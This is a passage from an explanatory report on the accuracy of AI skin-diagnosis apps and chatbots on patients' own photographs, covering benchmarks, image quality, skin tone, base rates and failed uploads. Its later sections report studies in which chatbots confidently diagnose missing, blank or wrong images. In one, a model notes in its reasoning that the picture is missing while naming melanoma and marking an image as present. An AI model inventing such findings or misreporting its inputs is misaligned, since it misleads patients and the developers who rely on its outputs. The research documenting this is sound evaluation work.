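These simulated patients were easier to interview than real ones. For the test with actors, the researchers chose the photographs before writing the medical histories, and specialists made sure that each history and photograph together pointed to the diagnosis. The software patients were instructed to answer truthfully. Real patients forget things and mention details unrelated to the rash. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) reports that AMIE can now hold live video consultations, but gives no accuracy figures for skin conditions.

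### Higher scores on one disease

*Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis* (Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The researchers showed four chatbots 303 photographs, 163 of psoriasis and 140 of conditions that resemble it, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 was right about whether the photograph showed psoriasis 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for ChatGPT-4o, 83.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

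A clinical photographer took every picture with a professional-style camera, in controlled lighting and from 15 to 30 centimetres away. About three quarters of the psoriasis lesions were moderate or severe, and most patients had fairly light skin. Three dermatologists who looked at the same photographs diagnosed every one correctly.

The dermatologists' scores show that this test was much easier than SCIN. ChatGPT-5 scored 93.1% on this test, seven points below the dermatologists, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 29.1% on SCIN, level with one dermatologist. The difference between the two chatbots' scores therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT-5 is three times as good.

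The psoriasis test also had more lenient scoring than the SCIN test. The chatbots could name any disease, but the accuracy figure depended only on whether they said psoriasis. If a chatbot mistook nummular eczema, which forms coin-shaped plaques, for ringworm, its answer would count as correct because it didn't say psoriasis. On SCIN the same answer would be wrong. Seven of the lookalike pictures showed mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, and calling one of them eczema would also have counted as correct.

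A program that answered "psoriasis" every time would have scored 54%, not far below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recognised only 38% of the psoriasis cases. A newer Gemini model did best on SCIN, so a chatbot's rank in one of these tests is a poor guide to its rank in another.

Results for rosacea, which causes facial redness, also vary. The National Rosacea Society's *AI for Rosacea Diagnosis Shows Both Promise and Shortcomings* summarises two studies of photographs. The first used an online dermatology database and four possible conditions. GPT-4o recognised 68% of the 53 rosacea pictures, and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B recognised 19%. Ten of the pictures were missed by every model, often because the features were ambiguous or looked like those of another condition.

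GPT-4o recognised all ten rosacea cases in a set of clinic photographs of acne and rosacea. Ten cases are too few to show that it rarely misses rosacea, because a model that recognises three in four cases would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

Researchers can also make a test easier by choosing typical pictures. For *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology*, two dermatologists reviewed 102 online images and kept only the 54 they agreed showed the classic signs of a condition. This is a reasonable first test of whether a model can recognise a disease at all, but it leaves out rashes that don't look typical, which people are more likely to need help with.

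### A melanoma score that hides false alarms

High figures for melanoma need particularly careful interpretation. *Evaluating GPT-4o for Automated Classification of Skin Lesions Using the HAM10000 Dataset* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 700 dermoscopic pictures, 100 from each of seven categories, and gave it the list of categories to choose from.

GPT-4o recognised 95% of the melanomas from the picture alone, and 83% when it also had the patient's demographic details and the site of the lesion. Only 22% of its melanoma answers were correct in the first run and 24% in the second. From these figures, it must have answered "melanoma" for about 60% of all the pictures in the first run and about half in the second, although melanoma made up only a seventh of the set. Of 100 actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches, it recognised one from the picture alone and three with the added details.

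False alarms would be a bigger problem at home, where melanoma is much rarer. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a photograph of one spot, 10 of the spots are melanomas, and GPT-4o performs as it did when given the patient's details. It would flag about 8 of the melanomas and 429 other spots, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. The actual number of false alarms would depend on what the other spots were, and phone photographs could change both that number and the number of melanomas flagged.

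### Older and cheaper models

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are all well behind the current models. Dolphin and Knowles tested more recent models from Google and Anthropic, but chose cheaper ones to save money and left out GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe their results as a floor on what AI can do. This is reasonable for the best available system, but a particular expensive model might not do better. In their test, the cheapest model, Gemini 3 Flash, did best at less than half a cent per case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about five times as much.

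Newer models have tended to be more accurate, though sometimes only slightly. On the psoriasis photographs, ChatGPT-5 was three percentage points more accurate than ChatGPT-4o. Lynch's skin cancer comparison included two newer flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the purpose-trained network still outperformed both. GPT-6 Astra often misclassified melanoma as basal cell carcinoma, whereas GPT-4o had labelled almost every lesion as melanoma. The comparison used biopsied lesions with dermoscopic pictures, so it doesn't show how well either flagship model would diagnose a rash from a patient's own photograph.

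## Why do tools do worse on patients' photographs than in published tests?

The biggest measured cause is that people send tools pictures of diseases that were rare or missing in the training pictures, and the tools make more mistakes on these. Blur, poor framing and stray marks add errors, and doctors use some information that no photograph shows. Several studies also find lower accuracy on dark skin, but the patients with dark skin in those studies often had different diseases from the other patients. Cancer is also much rarer among home users than in a clinic, so a larger share of a tool's cancer warnings would be false at home even if the tool worked equally well there.

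### An unfamiliar mix of conditions

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google classifier on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Clinic staff had photographed 1,681 of the patients, and another 569 had sent in their own pictures. The classifier chose among 419 conditions, using the pictures and the answers to 25 questions about history and symptoms.

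The classifier's top-3 accuracy was 82.6% on new cases from the sources of its training data, 73.6% on the clinics' photographs and 70.7% on the patients' own. Most of the drop came with the move to a new health system. The three-point difference between photographs taken by staff and those taken by patients could be due to chance.

The researchers then drew 500 cases from each group to match the mix of conditions in the training data, which had more acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles, and fewer infections such as ringworm and shingles. Accuracy rose to 83.6% on the clinics' photographs and 79.1% on the patients'. The researchers found no clear link between errors and age, sex or skin type. The only picture fault clearly linked to errors was a lot of clothing or background in the frame.

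The same study suggests that the mix is not the whole explanation. When the researchers adjusted the original test cases to match the Bay Area mix, accuracy fell to 78.9%, which accounts for less than half of the drop they were trying to explain. They matched only broad categories, so unfamiliar diseases within a category may account for some of the rest.

The patients' cases also seem to have been easier. The dermatologists who originally assessed the cases scored 87.3% on the patients' photographs and 78.7% on the clinics'. In cases where all three dermatologists on the reference panel agreed, the classifier scored 82% on the clinics' photographs but 72% on the patients', while the original dermatologists stayed above 90% on both. The patients' photographs probably made the classifier somewhat less accurate, and the easier cases hid this effect.

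Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested a more extreme change of diseases. They took a network trained on moles, skin cancers and similar growths, kept its settings fixed, and trained a simple classifier on the visual features it produced. On familiar growths, the balanced accuracy (the average of the scores for each category) was 62%. On SCIN, the collection of the public's own photographs, it was 21% across seven broad groups such as infections and inflammatory conditions, where guessing would give about 14%.

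The simple classifier was trained on SCIN examples, so a missing label can't explain the result. The network's features captured little of what separates one kind of rash from another. But the network was trained on dermoscopic pictures, and SCIN is mostly phone photographs, so some of the drop may come from the change of camera.

Some patients have conditions that are not on a classifier's list. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, 10.3% of one set of patients' photographs showed conditions outside the 184 that ModelDerm covered. The app's first suggestion was correct for 46.5% of that set, compared with 60.1% for dermatologists, so the missing conditions could explain up to ten points of the 14-point gap.

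### Blur, light and distance

The best way to measure the effect of picture quality is to photograph the same patient several times. Saade, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 360 patients in Beirut to photograph their skin without help, and then again after brief advice on lighting, focus and framing. A trainee dermatologist took a third set. Doctors who had not met the patients matched the clinic's diagnosis for 79% of the unaided pictures, 84% of those taken after advice and 87% of the trainee's. The difference between 84% and 87% could be due to chance, so brief advice may recover much of the accuracy lost when patients take pictures without help.

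The 79% is at the top of the range for such studies. *Store-and-Forward Images in Teledermatology*, a review, found that dermatologists' diagnoses from patients' photographs matched those made in person in roughly 40% to 80% of cases.

Poor photographs may reduce software's accuracy more than a doctor's. On the melanoma forum pictures, ModelDerm's top-1 accuracy was 43.2% for photographs of adequate quality and 32.9% for the others, while general physicians scored 35.8% and 38.4%. Han and colleagues also found that ModelDerm's sensitivity for cancer fell from 74.1% to 52.6% on the poorer pictures, while its specificity rose from 73.1% to 82.7%. Poor pictures made the app more likely to rate a lesion as benign, and for a home user a missed cancer is more dangerous than a false alarm.

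Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, found the same pattern when they gave a commercial network a dermoscopic picture and an ordinary close-up of each of 350 lesions. Its sensitivity was 88.2% on the dermoscopic pictures and 60.5% on the close-ups, while its specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. It missed 8 of the 106 melanomas on the dermoscopic pictures and 38 on the close-ups. Lowering the warning threshold raised sensitivity on the close-ups to only 69.7%.

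The network had not been trained on close-ups, so it's unclear from the study how much of the loss came from missing detail and how much from an unfamiliar kind of picture. The phone may not be the problem, since sensitivity was 65% on the 39 close-ups that professionals took with a phone, slightly higher than on those from larger cameras. But 39 pictures are too few for a firm comparison.

Even small changes in a picture can alter a tool's answer. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanomas from moles and tested them on repeated pictures from the same clinic visit. For 24 of 79 lesions, the main network gave a warning on some pictures and not on others. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, produced wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

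How often patients take poor pictures depends on who they are and what they photograph. In a separate analysis of the Bay Area cases, *Differences between Patient and Clinician Submitted Images* (Rikhye, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients' photographs had more blur and more background than clinics', and that older patients' photographs were more often blurred. *Achieving integrated self-directed Cancer aftercare (ASICA) for melanoma* reports that 63% of the photographs sent in by people who had been treated for melanoma had some blur, and that only 41% were good enough for a clinical decision.

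By contrast, 85% of the 71 eczema photographs in *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* were good quality. Most of those patients had taken the pictures to show a doctor, and a patch of eczema is probably easier to focus on than a small mole.

### Skin tone

Public collections of skin pictures show mostly light skin, so networks trained on them have fewer examples of disease on dark skin to learn from. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin AI on a more diverse set of biopsied lesions. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that accuracy was lower on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on suitable pictures reduced the gap.

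*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined later results and found that tools did worse on darker skin. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion (0.5 is chance). Across six studies, the AUROC was 0.89 for skin types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and 0.82 for types IV to VI. This gap is nearly as large as the one between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphone use (0.81).

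We can't tell the cause from these averages, because the lighter- and darker-skinned patients may have had different diseases. Kunwor and colleagues therefore used the Daneshjou pictures, which have broadly similar diagnoses across skin tones. Results for the best and worst of three skin-tone groups differed by 10 to 18 percentage points, depending on the network. The darkest group did not always have the worst results, as the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest group.

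The test had only 55 to 77 pictures per group, so chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between the best and worst groups. Kunwor and colleagues had also trained their simple classifiers on other pictures from the same diverse collection. This resembles the further training that helped in 2022, so it may have removed part of the gap before the test.

All the patients in the Ugandan test of First Derm's app had very dark skin. The app missed every fungal infection, but Kamulegeya and colleagues report that it identified 80% of the dermatitis pictures. Skin tone alone can't explain that difference, which is another reason to look at the disease as well as skin tone.

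The Bay Area study found no link between skin type and errors, but only ten of the patients who sent their own photographs were recorded as having type V or VI skin. According to the commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?*, when the FDA authorised the first AI skin-cancer device for primary care in 2024, it also warned that there was little evidence on the device's sensitivity for skin types IV to VI.

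### Ink, rulers and other misleading marks

A network can learn to rely on anything that often appears with a diagnosis. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, so a network can learn from its training pictures to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Young and colleagues cite an earlier finding that surgical ink made a network give more false alarms for melanoma.

Rulers could skew a network's scores in the same way if clinicians mostly measured the lesions that worried them. A network that had learned to associate rulers with cancer might also score home photographs too low, because few people put a ruler beside a mole.

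Published tests often exclude photographs with such marks or remove the marks. Kamulegeya and colleagues excluded pictures with pen circles or arrows, and Vollmer and colleagues cropped their close-ups to reduce skin markings. Both were sensible ways to test how well the software assesses skin, but when a patient circles a mole before photographing it, nobody will exclude the picture or crop out the circle.

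### What a photograph leaves out

Even a sharp, well-lit photograph can't show how a lesion feels. In *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies*, two clinicians described trouble judging lesions from patients' pictures because they couldn't feel the surface or see how the lesion responded when they moved the skin. Other clinicians said that some lesions were impossible to assess without seeing the patient, however good the image.

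Severity can also be hard to judge. In *Remote Rating of Atopic Dermatitis Severity Using Photo-Based Assessments*, dermatologists rated eczema about one point lower from photographs than in person, and the gap grew with severity. The remote raters had no information on itch, sleep or how much of the body the eczema covered.

A close-up shows only the spot the person chose. Saade and colleagues list the lack of a full-body examination among the limits of remote dermatology, because a doctor who looks at one lesion may overlook another. Someone who photographs a harmless growth on their arm could also have a melanoma on their back, and a correct diagnosis of the growth would not help them find it.

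A tool can at least collect the patient's history, but the benefit varies. *Integrating Patient Data Into Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* reviewed 11 studies, and all but one reported a considerable improvement when a classifier also used patient data such as age, sex and the site of the lesion. Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, found no such benefit when they added health-record data, including past illnesses and medicines, to phone pictures of lesions. Sensitivity went from 79% to 77% and specificity from 64% to 65%.

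The kind of information a tool receives with the photograph probably affects how well it performs. A list of medicines doesn't show whether a mole has grown. In one hospital study, SkinVision performed better when its assessment also included questions about symptoms and appearance.

### When cancer is rare

When cancer is rarer among the people using a tool, a smaller share of its warnings and a larger share of its all-clears are correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose 10,000 people use a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

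| | 1% have cancer | 30% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 3,000 |
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,400 |
| Share of warnings that are right | About 4% | About 66% |
| Cleared people who have cancer | 1 in 793 | About 1 in 20 |

The 30% column is close to the share of cancerous lesions in many published tests. Freeman and colleagues' review includes six studies that used biopsy or clinical diagnosis as the standard. In five of them, 18% to 35% of the lesions were cancerous or, in one study, precancerous. In two other studies, people chose which of their own spots to check, and the share was 5% to 8%. Those people were at a skin cancer event or a specialist clinic, so the share among home users is probably lower still.

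If 1% of the lesions checked are cancer, the tool warns about roughly 22 harmless lesions for every cancer it catches. A warning still raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 4%, but a frightened user could easily think the chance is much higher.

When 1% of the people tested have cancer, a low-risk result looks very dependable, since only one in 793 people given that result has cancer. This is mostly because the disease is rare. If poor photographs cut the invented tool's sensitivity to 60%, it would miss 40 of the 100 cancers, yet more than 99% of its low-risk results would still be correct.

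The forum test of ModelDerm shows the same thing with real pictures. At the more cautious of two thresholds, 95.7% of the app's benign ratings matched the specialists' opinion, but the app missed a third of the lesions they considered malignant. An advertisement could therefore badly mislead readers by quoting only the first figure, even though that figure is accurate.

The 1% figure also applies to an average user. Someone whose mole is growing or bleeding has a higher risk to begin with, so an all-clear should reassure them less. If their risk were 30% before using the tool, a low-risk result would still leave about a 5% chance of cancer.

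### Training that narrowed the gap

Some of the loss is reversible without retraining. Rikhye and colleagues used a fifth of the Bay Area cases to adjust their classifier and tested it on the rest. Before the adjustment, it achieved 72.6% on the clinics' photographs and 69.7% on the patients'. Rescaling its scores to suit the local mix of conditions raised these figures to 76.8% and 77.8%.

Retraining helped more, but how much depended on which cases were used. Adding a random fifth of the local cases to the training data gave an accuracy of 74.2% on the clinics' photographs and 77.1% on the patients'. Favouring conditions that had been uncommon in the original training data raised these figures to 83.7% and 80.2%. Retraining only the classifier's last layer on cases chosen this way, then rescaling the scores, gave the best results, 85.9% and 84.2%. The second figure is close to the dermatologists'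 86.8% on the patients' photographs.

This is good evidence that a tool can work about as well on patients' photographs as on those taken in a clinic. But the adjustment used labelled cases from the same health system as the test. A company that sells an app worldwide may not know which diseases its users have, and an adjustment that suits California could be wrong for Uganda.

Broader training from the start also helps. In Kunwor and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on a wide range of skin diseases scored 36% on the SCIN groups, against 21% for the cancer-trained one. With only ten labelled pictures per group to train the simple classifier, the broader network scored 41% and the cancer-trained one 19%. Even 41% across seven groups is far too low for a patient to rely on.

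Developers can also generate artificial photographs of skin tones and diseases for which they have few real ones. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) reports that this approach can make classifiers fairer when patients differ from those in the training data.

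## What do the tools do with an irrelevant, blank or missing photograph?

A plain classifier names a disease for any picture, because it has no way to reject one. A chatbot can decline to diagnose, but in tests many chatbots have confidently described and diagnosed photographs that did not exist. How often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of the request, and one recent model almost always declined. Most of these tests used artificial prompts, so they show that such errors can happen but are weaker evidence of how often they happen to people at home.

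### Kinds of unsuitable input

| Input | How it happens | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The upload fails, or the user forgets to attach the file | Whether the message contains a picture |
| Blank image | A finger covers the lens, or the file opens as a black frame | Whether the pixels vary |
| Unrelated object | The user picks a receipt or a pet from the camera roll | What the picture shows |
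| Wrong body part | The message describes a foot, but the picture shows an elbow | Whether the picture and the text match |
| Hidden lesion | A plaster, hair or thick cream covers the spot | Whether the lesion is visible |
| Unreadable picture | The photograph is too dark, blurred or distant | Whether there is enough detail |
| Unfamiliar disease | The training pictures did not include the condition | Often nothing that the user could see |
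| Screenshot or synthetic image | The user sends a picture from a website or one that an AI program made | Screen borders, captions or file data, if any remain |

A photograph of a carpet and a photograph of a rare disease are both out-of-distribution inputs for a skin classifier, which means they are unlike its training data. Only the carpet photograph is irrelevant, because the person with the rare disease has sent the right picture and the fault is in the tool.

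Tests of ModelDerm and First Derm's app on patients' photographs showed that unreadable pictures and unfamiliar diseases are common. Counts of failed uploads and of irrelevant photographs, such as pictures of carpets, are hard to find. The main tests of chatbots include missing, blank or mismatched pictures, but not screenshots or synthetic images of skin.

### Why a classifier always names a disease

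Suppose the woman with the dark mole on her calf presses the button too early and photographs the carpet. Her app's classifier has three categories and calculates a score for each from any grid of pixels. If the carpet produces scores of 2.0 for a benign mole, 1.0 for seborrhoeic keratosis and 0.1 for melanoma, the shares are 66%, 24% and 10%, the same as for her mole.

Converting scores to shares can also hide the fact that every score was low, which might suggest that the picture resembles none of the three categories. The classifier raises *e* to the power of each score, so subtracting 10 from every score divides all the results and their total by the same amount and leaves the shares unchanged. For example, scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 still give 66%, 24% and 10%.

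If a user photographs her carpet instead of her mole and the app gives a melanoma probability between 5% and 20%, the result depends on the app's threshold for a warning. At a threshold of 5%, she gets a false alarm. At 20%, she gets an all-clear, which is more dangerous because she may believe the app has checked her mole.

The network also gives a diagnosis for an all-black picture. Its settings don't change after training, so identical black pictures get identical scores, and every user who sends one gets the same diagnosis, the one with the highest score. To prevent this, a developer has to add a safeguard, such as an input check before the classifier or an extra category for "none of these".

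A 2019 contest tested how algorithms classify diseases that were not in their training data. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which collects skin images for research, gave entrants 25,331 dermoscopic pictures in eight categories to train on. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, the test set had 8,238 pictures, including 2,047 from an "unknown" category absent from the training data. Combalia and colleagues (2022) report in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* that the top 25 algorithms misclassified 47.1% of the pictures from untrained categories as malignant.

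Three of the eight training categories were cancers, and a fourth was actinic keratosis, which is precancerous. A program that chose among the eight at random would have picked a cancer 38% of the time, or 50% if actinic keratosis counted as malignant. The best algorithms in the contest therefore classified unfamiliar diseases as malignant about as often as random choice would have.

Combalia and colleagues warn that such errors would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. A classifier could also make the opposite error and label a rare cancer that isn't on its list as a harmless mole.

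These algorithms are seven years old, and the contest used dermoscopic pictures of skin lesions, so we can't use the 47.1% figure to predict what a current phone app would do with a photo of a carpet. But a classifier that lists only skin conditions still has to return one of them, whatever the photo shows.

### Mirages and hallucinations

A vision-language model isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can reply that there is no photograph. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often leading models do so. The paper defines a "mirage" as an answer that describes a picture nobody supplied, without any sign of doubt.

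A mirage occurs when a model describes an image it never received, as when the woman's upload fails and the chatbot still describes a ragged border on her mole. In a hallucination, the model adds false details to an otherwise real task, such as describing a ragged border that her mole does not have after she sends a clear photograph. Later researchers extended the term "mirage" to answers about blank and unrelated pictures.

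A chatbot can give a correct diagnosis without a photograph. Most moles are benign, so the answer "benign mole" will usually be right. Checking that answer against a biopsy would not reveal that it was not based on the patient's skin.

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, ranging from skin lesions to number plates, and sent them without any pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They then used GPT-5 to classify each reply, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Asked about the form of "the skin lesion shown", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a raised, flat-topped plaque more than a centimetre across, with scaling or crusting.

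The questions strongly implied that there was a picture, but someone who forgot to attach one would probably write similarly. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which might seem a sensible precaution, raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a picture of "my skin mole". The prompt said there was one attachment, but there was none. Melanoma was among the most common diagnoses. The researchers did the same for brain scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings and pathology slides. Some replies reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but invented diseases were more common overall.

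### Why training doesn't teach a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train these models. A training example has a picture, a question about it and the correct answer. The less likely the model rated that answer, the more the training program penalises it.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores the picture has only a limited extra penalty over the best possible model that uses it. The extra penalty is I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), where A is the answer, V the picture, Q the question and H the remaining uncertainty about the answer. This is the uncertainty that the picture removes once the question is known.

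A model gains less from using the picture when the answer is easier to guess from the question. Suppose, for example, that nine in ten training pictures paired with the question "Is this mole benign?" show a benign mole. The uncertainty before looking at the picture is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if benign and malignant moles were equally common. Even a model that read every picture perfectly could reduce the average penalty by only 0.47 bits per question.

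Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so training never penalises the model for failing to decline them. Training on blank and wrong pictures, with a refusal as the correct answer, sharply reduces mirages.

The same theory may also explain why invented diagnoses are so often alarming. If a model responds as though it had the sort of picture that usually accompanies the question, it will tend to assume that the picture shows disease, because people collect and publish more pictures of disease than of healthy skin. This explanation rests on an assumption about how the model behaves, while the result about penalties is proved.

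### Test scores without pictures

Mirages also make published accuracy figures harder to interpret. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The percentage is a model's score without the pictures divided by its score with them. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the pictures and 43.8% (456 of 1,042) without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Part of that 71% is luck, because each question had up to five options and random guessing among five would get 20% right.

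When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most question categories, so luck doesn't explain all of its accuracy without images. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the pictures removed. On new questions, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently gave away many of the answers.

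The skin tests that gave a model only a photograph and a standard request are less vulnerable to this problem, because the text was the same for every patient. In the test on the SCIN photographs, for example, the models' accuracy from photographs alone could not have come from the patients' descriptions. When the models also received the patients' details, some correct answers may have come from the text.

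### "Skin mole" and "skin lesion"

A few words about the patient can determine whether a chatbot invents a diagnosis and which diagnosis it invents. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a "skin mole", a brain scan or a chest X-ray, but included no picture. As in the Gemini experiment, the prompt stated that there was one attachment. Some prompts contained no personal details, and others gave the user's age, sex and race. Each model answered each version 100 times.

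The table gives each model's most common invented diagnosis for the "skin mole" and the share of replies that contained it.

| Person in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | None | Benign mole, 16% | Benign mole, 2% |
| White man, 32 | Benign mole, 3% | Benign mole, 47% | None |
| White man, 65 | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% | None |
| White woman, 65 | Melanoma, 5% | Melanoma, 30% | Benign mole, 1% |
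| Black man, 65 | None | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 58% | None |
| Black woman, 65 | None | Seborrhoeic keratosis, 47% | None |

Claude gave no diagnosis in any of the 100 replies to the prompt without personal details. When the prompt included "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra then changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude again gave no diagnosis in any reply. Three paraphrases of the prompt for the same man produced results similar to one another, so not every change of wording affected Claude's answers.

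The wording made less difference to GPT-5.4. It named seborrhoeic keratosis most often for older women described as "brown", 62% of the time with "skin mole" and 65% with "skin lesion". A developer who tested both models only with "skin lesion" might wrongly conclude that Claude never invents skin diagnoses, but would get a representative result for GPT-5.4.

Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the models may have been reproducing differences in how common the diseases are, stereotypes in their training text, or both. Vohra's experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the answer contained no information about the person's own mole. A false melanoma diagnosis would at least send a patient to a doctor, but a Black patient with melanoma whose photograph failed to upload might stay at home after reading that it was a harmless growth.

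Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a skin diagnosis in no more than 1% of replies for any group, and in 2% when the prompt had no personal details. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had often invented one in response to a very similar prompt. The two experiments used different reply formats and settings, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement, but the result shows that invented diagnoses need not be frequent. The comparison with Claude is also imperfect, because Claude ran without extended reasoning while the other two models used a medium setting. Anthropic's system disables extended reasoning when a developer forces replies into a fixed format.

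### A refusal in the text and melanoma in the form

Vohra required the models to fill in a form for every reply, with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning, among others. The models could leave the diagnosis blank. In 62 of its 94 invented diagnoses for the older white man, Claude wrote in the reasoning field that the picture was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. In the other 32, it did not mention the missing picture in its reasoning.

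A person who reads the whole reply would probably notice the problem, but software might miss it. An app that displays the diagnosis field beside a coloured risk rating would show melanoma in all 94 cases. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, but Claude answered yes in all 100 replies, so a developer could not have relied on that field to catch the error.

The order of the fields may have contributed. Vohra lists the diagnosis before the reasoning, and a language model writes its output in sequence. If Claude filled in the form in that order, it had already written "melanoma" when it began the reasoning. Vohra did not test whether a different order would help.

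### Failed uploads in an ordinary chat

Asadi and colleagues included the phrase "number of image attachments: 1", which real users don't usually type, to imitate the information that software attaches to a message with a picture. Vohra's form is closer to what another company's app might send to a chatbot's model than to an ordinary chat. Such an app could collect a user's age and sex, send them with the photograph, and read the diagnosis from a fixed field in the reply. If the app lost the photograph but still reported an attachment, the model would receive something close to Vohra's prompt.

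People who use a chatbot's own website or app may be better protected. Asadi and colleagues ran their main tests through APIs, which developers use to connect their software to a model. They report that the consumer versions flagged missing pictures more often. But when a prompt explicitly mentioned an attachment, the consumer versions produced mirages about as often as the APIs did.

Results for the same model can also conflict. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test in which the company removed the images from a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Asadi and colleagues, however, included GPT-5 among the models with high mirage rates. The tests used different questions and settings, and OpenAI's figure is for the version with extended reasoning, so neither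 result establishes GPT-5's rate for patients' questions.

The risk to users also depends on how often pictures fail to arrive. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one upload in 200 failed without the user noticing. If the tool invented a diagnosis in 60% of those cases, about 3 users in 1,000 would get a diagnosis based on no picture. A good app should be able to bring the rate of unnoticed failures close to zero, since checking whether a file has arrived requires no medical judgement.

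### Blank and mismatched pictures

When models are given the wrong picture, their results depend on what it shows. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 questions, pairing each question with a black image, a wrong picture of the same general kind and a picture from another field. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, the mirage rate was 74% on black images, 38% on wrong pictures of the same kind and 24% on pictures from another field.

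The model did worst on the black image, even though that is the easiest for a person to recognise. The scoring may partly explain this. A reply to an unrelated picture did not count as a mirage if it described what the picture really showed, but a black image contains nothing to describe.

The rates ranged from 45% to 88% across all ten models and all three kinds of unsuitable picture. These are probably overestimates, because the AI judge labelled some replies as mirages when human reviewers did not. The overall rate for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 45% to 39% and then 28% as the model grew about tenfold.

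Newer and larger commercial models also did badly in *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models the correct picture for a quarter of the requests and an unsuitable one for the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76% of the requests with unsuitable pictures, and GPT-5.4 answered 97%. These percentages are the paper's mirage rates multiplied by four thirds, because the paper reports mirages as a share of all requests, including those with the correct picture. In one example, GPT-5.4 received an unrelated picture with a question about an abdominal scan, and named the liver.

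The instructions to answer directly without an explanation, and to give only a letter for multiple-choice questions, help explain these very high rates. A model that can give only a letter has little opportunity to mention that the picture is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar instruction doubled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate, from 45% to 90%. When Miah and colleagues told the models to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank before answering, Claude's rate fell to 15% and GPT-5.4's to 24%. Several weaker models improved much less, and one still accepted every unsuitable picture.

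Neither study used a set of patients' skin photographs. Their questions were about X-rays, pathology slides, documents, street scenes and video, and many asked about a specific detail. A patient is more likely to ask "what is this?", and if the photograph shows a carpet, the chatbot can say so. But if the patient photographs the wrong mole, the question still fits the picture, and the chatbot has no way to know that the patient meant another one.

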